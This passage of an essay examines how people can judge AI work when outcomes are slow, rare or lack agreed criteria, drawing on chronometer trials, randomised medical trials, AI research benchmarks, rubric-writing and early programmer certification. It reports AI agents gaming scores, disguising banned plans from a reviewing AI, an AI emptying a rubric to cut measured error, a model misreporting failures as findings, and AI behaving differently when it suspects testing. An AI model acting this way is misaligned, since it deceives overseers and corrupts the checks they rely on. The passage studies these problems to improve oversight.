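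John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, worked up to this test in stages. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* describes how he tried his first sea clock on the River Humber and then on a voyage to Lisbon in 1736. On the way home he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. His fourth timekeeper, H4, looked like a large pocket watch. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761, and the trial seemed to go well.

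The Board of Longitude, which judged the prize, decided that the experiments so far had "not been sufficient", according to minutes in the Cambridge Digital Library. It gave Harrison £2,500 and ordered a second voyage, this time to Barbados. The Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to work out the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter, because calculating the watch's error required knowing the true longitude from another source. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives H4's error at Barbados as 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, or 9.6 geographical miles, which was within the 30 miles the Act allowed.

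The Board agreed that H4 had met the strictest limit, but it did not recommend paying the full £20,000. Harrison would get £10,000, less what he had already received, for explaining how the watch worked. He would get the other half once other makers could produce similar watches. Parliament made these terms law in 1765.

Bennett (2014), in *James Short and John Harrison*, explains the Board's reasoning that even if an obsessive maker perfected one watch for one voyage, it would not help the rest of the navy unless ordinary watchmakers could build more. Harrison, in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, replied that the 1714 Act had fixed the test and that he had passed it. A second watch, he argued, would prove only that he could repeat his own work. Oxford University Press (2020) agrees that the Act clearly defined how to judge success. But the Act required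 a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and a single watch from a single maker met that description only in part.

The Board had reason to want both more voyages and a copy. Suppose a poor watch's longitude error after six weeks has a standard deviation of two degrees. It would come within half a degree by luck about 20% of the time, but on two voyages in a row only about 4% of the time. More voyages can therefore rule out luck, but only a copy made by someone else can show that the method doesn't depend on its inventor. The Board paid the watchmaker Larcum Kendall to make a copy, which kept time well on James Cook's second voyage. But the Board made a mistake by adding this condition after Harrison had spent about 40 years working towards the old one.

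The two sides couldn't even agree on what the watch's readings meant. When Maskelyne tested H4 at Greenwich in 1766, it gained 11 minutes 50 seconds in one six-week period. Uncorrected, that error would put a ship's longitude off by almost three degrees. Harrison answered that a steady gain of 16.9 seconds a day does no harm, because a navigator who knows the rate can subtract it. He was right about the principle, but he had calculated the rate from the same six weeks of readings he was correcting, which no navigator could do at sea. He blamed Maskelyne for not measuring the rate first. If they had agreed before the test how to set the rate, the same readings could not have supported both conclusions.

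An AI model is easier to copy than a watch because its files can be copied exactly. The developer's next version is more like a watch from a different maker, so the old version's record doesn't show that the new one works.

### What would have happened anyway

Harrison's judges could compare the longitude from his watch with the true longitude. To judge a treatment, doctors need to know what would have happened to the same patients without it, which they never observe.

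In 1946 British doctors had a small supply of streptomycin, a new antibiotic that looked promising against tuberculosis. Crofton, who worked on the trial of the drug, explains in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that some forms of the disease had killed almost everyone who had them, so any recovery was convincing evidence that the drug worked. But patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered without it, so the Medical Research Council (MRC) tested the drug in these patients by comparing two groups. Both got bed rest, which was the standard treatment, and one also got streptomycin.

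The statistician Austin Bradford Hill drew up lists of random numbers to assign patients to groups. Staff opened the sealed envelope containing a patient's assignment only after accepting that patient into the trial. The envelopes mattered because doctors who can predict which treatment comes next may steer healthier patients towards one of the groups, as *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains. The specialists who graded the X-rays didn't know which treatment a patient had received.

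After six months, 51 of the 55 patients on streptomycin (93%) were alive, compared with about 71% of the 52 patients on bed rest alone. Crofton counts 15 deaths in the bed-rest group, though other accounts give 14. The drug's apparent benefit was therefore about 22 percentage points, much less than the 93% survival rate would suggest on its own. If streptomycin had done nothing, random allocation would have favoured it this strongly in fewer than one trial in 100.

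The trial also showed that a result can depend heavily on how long patients are followed. In the next six months, eight more patients died in the streptomycin group, where the bacteria had often become resistant to the drug, and nine more died in the other group. Doctors soon found that combining streptomycin with a second drug worked far better and reduced resistance.

A randomised trial can test AI advice that experts would reject, and it can also correct people's impressions of AI. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools are long out of date, but the trial revealed a slowdown that the programmers had not noticed.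 In a follow-up, some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the trial risked underestimating its benefit.

### Testing AI on results it cannot have seen

An AI model's training data may contain the answers to old questions. Evaluators can avoid this problem with a prospective test, in which they record the AI's answers before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which collects forecasts of future events from people and AI models and scores them later. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Evaluators can check the consistency of such forecasts immediately, but must wait for the outcomes to measure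 their accuracy.

A quicker test uses research that people finished after the model's training data ended. The evaluator describes an experiment without giving the result and asks the AI to predict it. Wen, Si and colleagues did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They showed pairs of research ideas to a system built on GPT-4.1 and asked which idea in each pair had worked better. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 pairs. On a set of pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The experimental results made it possible to score the system's predictions even though a panel of those experts could not have written a useful answer key.

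This test works only if the AI hasn't seen the result. An AI with web access might look it up, and a later version of the model may have been trained on the paper. Chandra and colleagues guarded against this by using unpublished physics problems. Published research is also a biased sample, because researchers often don't publish experiments that fail. An AI that has learned which ideas make good papers might do well on the test and still be bad at choosing which experiments to run.

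An originated task has no finished research to hide from the AI, so an evaluator can test the AI on related tasks, or split the task into predictions that can be checked later. For example, the agent-market monitor could predict that prices will stay high for a week after the cost of supplies falls. If such predictions keep coming true, the monitor has learned something about the market, though not necessarily which behaviour is harmful.

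### Starting small

When only real use will produce results, an overseer can begin with a few low-stakes cases and allow more as results accumulate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 uses without a failure, the overseer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

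If the next stage has 1,000 uses, the overseer should be prepared for about 30 failures. Limiting the loss from each to £1,000 would keep the expected cost to at most about £30,000. If that stage also has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.3%, and a stage of 10,000 uses would again have an expected cost of at most about £30,000. Something must actually hold losses to the limit, such as a cap on what the system can spend or people's ability to reverse what it does.

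A small first stage can also show that a promising method isn't ready to extend. For example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried an AI-designed training method on Anthropic's production systems, and it made no clear difference.

Some harm doesn't appear at a small scale. Even if ten trading agents compete normally, ten thousand may learn to keep prices high together. A capable AI might also infer from the limits that people are testing it, and behave differently once the limits are gone. The 3/*n* rule applies only if the next uses are like the last ones, so an overseer who raises the stakes or adds more agents should treat part of the earlier record as evidence about a different situation.

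### When results are a poor guide

Results may come too late to be useful. The streptomycin trial took 15 months, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Evaluators can look at earlier signs, such as X-rays, but must then check whether those signs predict the outcomes they care about. Six months into the trial, doctors could still grow tuberculosis bacteria from 47 of the 55 patients on streptomycin. This was a warning sign that the early difference in deaths did not reveal.

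Other results are too dangerous to wait for. Anaesthetists learned a great deal from accident records, but each accident harmed only one patient. If an AI could crash a market, the first informative failure might also be the worst, and no overseer should let it happen just to learn from it.

People often see results only for the advice they accept. Finley's forecasts had no effect on tornadoes, so he could fill in all four boxes of the table. But a bank that blocks a payment never learns whether the payment was honest. To find out, it could let a small random share of suspicious payments through and accept the losses from any that are fraudulent. Suppose it flags 500 payments, lets 25 of them through, and ten turn out to be fraudulent. It can then estimate that 40% of the flagged payments were fraudulent, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, so it has probably been refusing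 many honest customers.

The overseer of the agent-market monitor could run a randomized trial on minor alarms, choosing at random which ones to act on and comparing what happens to prices. The results would be harder to interpret than those of a medical trial, because halting one group of agents can change what the others do. Such trials would show whether intervention lowers prices, but they could not settle whether high prices count as harm when the agents never agreed on them.

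### How long the monitor would have to run

Suppose people agree that the monitor's most important job is to catch a kind of market collapse expected once in 1,000 days. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of days, so the overseer has to count how many collapses a monitor catches instead of how many days it gets right.

If the chance of a collapse is 0.1% each day, the chance of seeing none in *n* days is 0.999ⁿ. The overseer would have to wait 2,995 days, or about eight years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Catching one collapse would show very little about the monitor, since a monitor that catches only half of all collapses would have a 50% chance of catching that one.

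To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches more than a share *s* of collapses, it must catch *k* in a row, where *s*ᵏ is at most 0.05:

| Claim about the monitor | Collapses it must catch without a miss | Expected trial days | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches more than 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 14 |
| Catches more than 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 79 |
| Catches more than 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 819 |

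If the monitor missed one collapse, the overseer would need data on 46 collapses in total to support the 90% claim, which would take about 126 years. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every collapse the monitor misses, and that neither the monitor nor the trading agents change in the meantime.

Running the monitor in 100 similar markets at once would shorten the 29,000 days to 290. But if the agents in all 100 markets used the same model, a single flaw could cause collapses in many of them on the same day. The overseer might then record 29 collapses but learn about only one kind of failure.

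## Writing criteria for open-ended AI work

The estimate of how long the agent-market monitor would have to run assumed that people had agreed on what it should catch. Without that agreement, there is nothing to count. Similarly, Lean can't check a proof without a statement of what is to be proved, and Finley's critics needed to know what counted as a tornado. For much open-ended work, nobody has written a comparable criterion, so people have to write one and find out whether it is good.

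AI research is a useful example. AI companies are keen to automate it, so researchers have tested AI on many parts of it. Some of those parts have clear criteria, and others have hardly any.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. For example, if an engineer claims to have made a program faster, anyone can time it.

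Ordinary empirical science takes more judgment. Reviewers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith puts mathematics in this group too, because mathematicians have strong and well-established ways of checking it. Experiments and proofs can't settle conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future. People evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

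One project can need all of these. An engineer can count how many planted cases of collusion the agent-market monitor catches, and an economist can test whether its alarms predict higher prices. Neither result answers the conceptual question of whether high prices count as harm when the agents never agreed on them.

Carlsmith's essay is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It proposes automating the empirical part first, then using the resulting AI researchers to improve how people judge the conceptual part. People could judge the research itself with AI help. They could also study the AI that produced it, to see whether its good work on checkable problems carries over to problems they can't check. Carlsmith is unsure how far AI help can go, and finds it hard to see how such help would let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory.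 Studying the AI could also fail, because a scheming AI might do honest work only where people can check it.

### Ten failures that people could already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the kind of alignment work where progress can be measured by a score. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and received a score.

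The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that agents couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on the others, which was already a judgment about what counts as fixing the problem.

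The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

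For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because they could see a score and try again, while the researchers could not. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so part of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine.

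A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

People picked the ten alignment failures and built the benchmarks, so the agents never had to decide what an alignment failure is. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to work towards.

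### Which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI judges which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question with no such number. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers independently scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first the researchers hardly agreed. One pair of researchers' preference matched the other pair's only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were trivial, such as when someone had misread a proposal, while others were about how well a technique would work. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 comparisons, and they estimate that researchers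 agree with the labels on these 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time on 92 pairs. Even that is barely distinguishable from guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that there are too few pairs to say much about which models are better.

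The 77% covers only comparisons on which researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Work of a new kind would probably produce more comparisons like the ones Baig and colleagues filtered out. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. When Wen, Si and colleagues asked experts to choose between research ideas with known results, the experts did no better than chance. So when a model disagrees with the labels in *TASTE*, the researchers may be wrong.

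AI looks much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them plan experiments, which a separate AI coder carried out. Sherburn measured taste by how much computing a model needed, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5's taste measured 2.3 times that of the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This measures how efficiently a model investigates a given problem, but not whether the problem was worth investigating.

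Giving agents a metric to improve doesn't guarantee success either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The researchers could measure this shortfall because they had the human technique for comparison.

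### A research group grades AI on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is often open-ended but has experienced judges. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results with rubrics, or lists of points that good work must satisfy, and applied the same standard it would to an employee.

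Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the points on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier points, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

The grader's experience matters. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A rubric that required only a clear finding with data behind it might have given this full marks. A grader has to know how such experiments go wrong to reject the finding.

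Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

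They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own work and could increase it. Epoch could tell that the human work was better because it had people who do that work for a living. With an originated task, the model's assessment of its own output might be the only one available.

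### Taking away the instructions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-BENCH*, measured how much AI depends on being told how to do research. They built 60 projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics, and wrote four versions of the instructions for each. Then they averaged the scores of 18 combinations of model and agent software:

| What the AI receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The goal, the data and a full procedure | 50.9 |
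| The goal, the data and the method, without the procedure | 29.1 |
| The goal and the data | 26.6 |
| The goal, the data and some irrelevant information | 27.0 |

The systems scored almost 22 points lower without the step-by-step procedure, and only another 2.5 points lower without the method as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing one. The best system scored 51.6 with only the goal and the data, slightly above the average score with full instructions.

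The criterion, meaning the goal, required outputs and scoring rules, is the same in all four versions, and it took a lot of work to produce. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on the benchmark, or more than 500 hours per project. If Zhou and colleagues had also withdrawn the goal and let each system decide what to achieve, they would have had no common basis for a score. Somebody would have had to judge whether each system had chosen a worthwhile goal, which is the kind of question on which the researchers in *TASTE* began with 53% agreement.

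### Turning expert judgment into a rubric

The usual way to get a criterion is to ask experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how Forum AI, which builds automated judges, does this. Its interviewers show experts actual AI answers instead of asking for general principles. They ask what the experts noticed, what they compared each answer with and what would have changed their minds. A small group turns the interviews into written standards, and other experts use those standards to label a set of answers.

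Those labels give the first warning of a bad criterion. Forum AI measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

If two experts disagree on 10% of answers and would disagree on 50% by chance, α is 0.8. When experts keep disagreeing about one standard, often its definition is ambiguous or its rating scale divides the cases in the wrong places, so the group rewrites the standard. But sometimes well-informed people hold different views, and Forum AI then asks a larger panel, which decides by majority vote if it can't agree.

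Agreement shows only that the experts apply the standard in the same way. They could reach an α of 1 by counting the words in each answer. To discover that a clear standard is wrong, somebody has to compare it with the purpose of the work. For example, an experienced practitioner might notice that an answer with full marks would harm a patient.

Once the standards are fixed, Forum AI builds an AI judge and adjusts it until its labels match the experts'. Developers may not change the standards to fit the judge. In a trial on whether AI answers about the news were neutral, the experts' agreement with one another was α = 0.72, and the judge's F1 score against their consensus was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Experts can catch the judge's departures from their judgment by labelling new cases and comparing their labels with the judge's. This comparison will not reveal a mistake in the standards, because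 the experts and the judge will both make it.

The white paper also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to explain why originated tasks are hard. Expert intuition deserves trust when the work has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback, but nobody has practised watching thousands of trading agents. Fraud analysts and market regulators could help write a rubric for the monitor, but they would be guessing about whatever is new in the job.

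### When AI rewrites the rubric

AI can write rubrics faster than experts can and revise them automatically. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of doing this in commercial use. In one project, an AI judge rated computer code from 1 to 5, and a second AI repeatedly rewrote the judge's rubric to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. The judge was typically off by 0.96 points.

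The second AI replaced the whole rubric with a meaningless placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote general comments and gave no ratings, and the testing software recorded a 3 wherever a rating was missing. The average error fell to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

For example, suppose the right scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that is always one point too generous gives 3, 4, 4 and 5, which puts the programs in the right order but has an average error of 1. Giving every program a 3 has an average error of only 0.5 but doesn't show which programs are better. Anyone who opened the new rubric would have seen that it was empty, and a test of whether the ratings put the programs in the right order would also have exposed the problem, but the measure the second AI was improving could not.

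In another of Wahi's cases, a software fault had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions about contracts. The AI deleted correct legal rules from its instructions to agree with a reversed decision. The score could not reveal this mistake either, because it was based on that reversed decision. Someone has to know the rules to see that the deletion was wrong.

Wahi now has one AI draft a change and another grade the draft, and neither can put it into effect. Fixed mechanical checks can reject a change that the grading AI has approved, and that AI can't overrule them. The tests also include cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. These precautions are sensible, but Wahi's evidence comes from one family of models and from sets of 9 to 100 cases. An AI model also produced most of the reference scores for code, after engineers had calibrated it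 on 15 of the 54 examples.

### Letting the world keep score

Some developers avoid rubrics by rewarding an AI for what happens in its environment, such as winning a game or writing a program that runs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these rewards alongside human labels, rubrics and AI judges. These outcomes are harder to dispute than a grade, but a person still chooses which ones to reward, and that choice can leave a specification gap like the one in the database that stopped storing data.

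A company might reward an AI help desk for every week with fewer complaints. The AI could earn that reward by solving customers' problems or by moving the complaints form where customers can't find it. Customers are the most likely to notice the difference, but the reward doesn't measure their experience, so the company also has to track something else, such as how many customers leave.

Other methods reward a model for being certain, or for answering a question the same way each time. These methods need no person or environment, so nothing outside the model provides evidence that the answers are good. Yang and colleagues warn that when a model, its tasks and its evaluators all develop together, they can adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stalls or declines. The remedy is to keep an independent criterion that does not develop with them, and for an originated task,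 people have to write that criterion too.

### What agents could learn from one another

AI agents may follow a different criterion from the written one. People in a new job often learn the real standard by watching what their colleagues get away with, and AI agents that share their work could do the same. The agents Chen and colleagues studied posted each result to a shared forum, with a copy of the code, so that the others could build on it.

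Cheats could spread the same way. One of the 39 cheats in that study was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. It reached the top three on its leaderboard, which the other agents could read. The monitor that caught it scanned the agents' records only after each run had ended.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a cheat could spread if agents copied it. Suppose that two new agents see each accepted cheat and 90% of them copy it. On average, one cheat then leads to 1.8 more, those lead to about 3.2, and the fifth step adds about 19. Real networks would slow this down because agents would start to see the same neighbours again, but a few cheats accepted early could set the standard for a large group.

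Rejecting cheats where other agents can see it might not prevent this. Teachers and employers enforce rules partly by letting others see rule-breakers punished, but an agent that sees a cheat rejected could also learn to hide cheating better. In eight of the 39 cases, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. An overseer could stop the agents from reading one another's work, but they might then perform worse. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents shared results, the agents' score on reducing sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although the researchers tried this only once. Removing only the cheats before other agents can read them would keep more of the benefit of sharing, if the overseer can recognise them in time.

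### Should AI propose its own standards?

The AI may know more about an originated task than anyone else. If the agent-market monitor has followed every trade for a year, it may have found patterns of harm that no regulator has named. People also can't write criteria quickly enough if each research project needs 500 hours of expert time. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, but those ideas were about how to reach a goal that people had set.

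The objection is that the AI would be marking its own work. This can go wrong even if the AI is honest. If the monitor can't detect silent collusion, it will probably leave silent collusion out of its definition of harm and then score well by that definition. Epoch found that models prefer their own output, which makes this more likely. The results of *TASTE* also make it more likely, as does METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations, none of which its researchers found useful. Asking a different AI to write the standard helps only if it doesn't share the monitor's blind spots. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes a similar objection to AI companies that evaluate their own products, and compares them to firms that audit their own accounts.

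The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can recognise good criteria for work they can't do themselves. They often can, at least in part, because judging whether a particular outcome is acceptable is easier than writing a rule that covers every outcome. That supports a middle course, in which AI drafts the criteria and people test them and decide whether to adopt them.

For the monitor, the overseer could ask AI systems from two developers to draft definitions of a harmful episode, and apply both to 10,000 recorded episodes. If the definitions agree on 9,940, traders, customers and regulators could read the other 60 and say which they consider harmful. They should also read a random sample of the episodes on which the definitions agree, since both may have left out the same thing. If they read 300 and disagree with none of the classifications, they can be fairly confident that fewer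 than 1% of the rest are wrong, which could still be nearly 100 episodes. Before adopting a definition, the overseer should use it to score a monitor that never raises an alarm and one that always does. If either scores well, the scoring has the same kind of fault as Wahi's. The overseer should then finalize the definition before grading the real monitor, which should be unable to change it.

People who read the 60 episodes might still disagree. Suppose 40 of the episodes involve high prices without any messages between the agents, and the readers split over whether this is harm. Suppose also that both definitions count 100 other episodes as harmful, and that the monitor caught 90 of those and none of the 40. Its sensitivity is 90% if high prices without messages are acceptable and 64% if they are not. Further study of the monitor can't settle which figure is right, so someone with authority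 over the market has to decide whether such prices count as harm.

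## How new occupations acquired standards

People have often had to decide what counts as good work in a job that nobody had done before. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) gives electricians and telephone operators as examples of such jobs, since nobody needed them before there were electrical and telephone wires. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) found that most Americans now work in job specialties introduced since 1940, and *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson) put the share at about 60% in 2018.

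Researchers usually estimate such figures from the US Census Bureau's list of job titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assume that 5% of its workers have new jobs. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead used the job descriptions that workers wrote on survey forms. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about a third. The 60% figure may therefore also be too high, but new work is still very common.

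### If AI does the new tasks

Economists have mostly assumed that people will do the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that automation lowers workers' share of income, and that new tasks raise it again because people have a comparative advantage in them. As a much simplified example, suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them. Workers then get 60% of income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 50%. If people then take on 20 new tasks, their share rises to 70/120, or 58%. If AI does all 20 instead, the workers' share falls further, to 50/120, or 42%.

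A later model by Restrepo (described in Fortune, 2026) allows for that second outcome. Computing power is scarce in the model, so it may go to work that further progress depends on, such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids, while people keep much of today's work. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want developers to aim for the first outcome. They imagine an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which would help the mechanics without taking work from others, because hardly anyone does that job yet. But they think companies see more profit in automating expertise than in creating demand for it.

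The main loss for oversight would be the expertise that people gain by doing new work. Autor and colleagues found that jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid about 5% more than comparable older jobs. The premium was about 1.6% for jobs introduced between 1980 and 2000, and there was none for those from the 1970s. They can't rule out that the newest jobs are just better jobs, but the pattern fits a skill that is scarce at first and then spreads. As the skill spreads, a new occupation gains people who can examine newcomers, inspect work and give evidence when something goes wrong.

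If AI does a task from the start, nobody gains experience of doing it. People may not be able to learn the task from the AI either because, as Autor and Thompson point out, AI can pick up skills that it usually can't explain. They expect new human work in guiding AI and interpreting its results. The overseer of the agent-market monitor would have a job like that, but would gain experience of overseeing the monitor rather than watching the market.

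### Hiring programmers before anyone could define a good one

There were no computer programmers in 1945. By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 and needed 50,000 more, according to *Programmer aptitude?* on The Computer Boys, a website by the historian Nathan Ensmenger. Nobody knew what background suited the job. One inquiry from the 1960s described a successful team that included a former farmer, a musician, a secretary and a mathematics graduate, who was considered the least competent.

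Employers thought programming talent was inborn and tried to detect it with logic and mathematics puzzles. By 1962, an estimated 80% of businesses used aptitude tests to hire programmers, and half of those used IBM's. The tests had a poor record even then. The RAND Corporation began testing programmers in 1952, and Tuseth's 1979 thesis reports that the correlation between the scores and supervisors' ratings was "not significantly different from zero".

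That could mean that the tests were useless, but the ratings may have been at fault too. If *r* is the true correlation between aptitude and performance, a study will on average observe

*r* × √(*R*₁*R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the test and the ratings, meaning how consistent each is, from 0 to 1. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the test has a reliability of 0.8, but supervisors agree so little about who is good that their ratings have a reliability of only 0.2. The observed correlation is then 0.2, which in a group of 50 programmers would not be distinguishable from zero. Reinstedt, Hammidi and colleagues (1964), in *Computer Personnel Research Group Programmer Performance Prediction Study*, gave a set of tests to 534 programmers at 24 companies, but they too compared the scores with rated job performance. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't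 make up for supervisors who have no shared idea of good programming.

The tests were also open to cheating. Ensmenger found that answers circulated among men in college fraternities and social clubs, the Clayman Institute for Gender Research reports, so a high score might show only that a candidate knew someone who had them. Employers kept using the tests because they had to sort large numbers of applicants and had nothing better. Anyone choosing among AI systems for an originated task will feel the same pressure to use whatever measure produces a number.

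### A certificate that employers ignored

In 1962 an association of data-processing staff, soon renamed the Data Processing Management Association (DPMA), announced an examination for people already in the field. Those who passed earned the Certificate in Data Processing and could call themselves Certified Data Processors. Candidates needed three years of experience and "high character qualifications". In the first year 1,048 people took the exam and 687 passed. By the end of 1965 almost 7,000 had taken it, and some large employers officially recognised it.

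The DPMA had also listed college courses that candidates must complete, but waived this rule for the first few years. When it began to enforce the rule, applications fell by more than 85%, and it backed down. Then in 1970 it announced that candidates would soon need a bachelor's degree. The head of its West Tennessee chapter complained that he and about a third of his members no longer qualified. An exam open to nearly every working programmer didn't prove much, but stricter entry requirements shut out experienced people for lacking courses that might have nothing to do with their work.

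Programmers also disagreed about what to certify. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose leaders came largely from universities, wanted a profession built on computer science, while businesses wanted people who could deliver a payroll system on time. The ACM considered warning employers not to rely on exams like the DPMA's, and its objections helped keep the word "professional" out of the certificate's name. In 1966 the DPMA conceded that it would be presumptuous to say the certificate assured competence. The DPMA's certification council could not agree to require the certificate of its officials.

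At a symposium in 1975, the computing specialist Fred Gruenberger said he feared that a certified programmer had either demonstrated the wrong skills or only learned to pass the exam. AI developers have the same two worries about benchmarks.

### From the software crisis to a licence

Meanwhile, large programs kept arriving late, over budget and full of faults. In October 1968 a NATO committee brought about 50 specialists to Garmisch in Germany to discuss the problem. The organisers chose the title "software engineering" to be provocative, because programming still lacked the theory and settled practices of other kinds of engineering. One speaker, Douglas McIlroy, proposed building programs from standard, mass-produced components. His proposal would have standardised the parts of a program but did not address who was qualified to write one.

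Some American legislators proposed licences for data-processing staff, but their bills had gained little support by the time EDP Analyzer (1976) reviewed them. The idea returned in 1998, when Texas began to license software engineers. In 1999 the ACM opposed licensing, arguing that knowledge of how to make software reliable was still too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. Supporters answered that faulty software could kill people just as a badly designed bridge could, and that somebody qualified should be accountable for it.

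In 2013, supporters of licensing software engineers in the United States eventually got a national professional engineering exam in the subject. Only 81 candidates took it over five sittings, and the national council that ran it ended it in 2019. Most software engineers could work without a licence and few employers asked for one, so too few people took the exam to show whether licensed engineers wrote safer software.

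### Checking programs instead of programmers

Employers could hire programmers without a licensing system or agreement on what makes a good programmer, because they could check the programs. They gave applicants small programming problems and looked at their earlier work. Once someone was hired, colleagues read their new code, automated tests ran after each change, and users complained when something broke.

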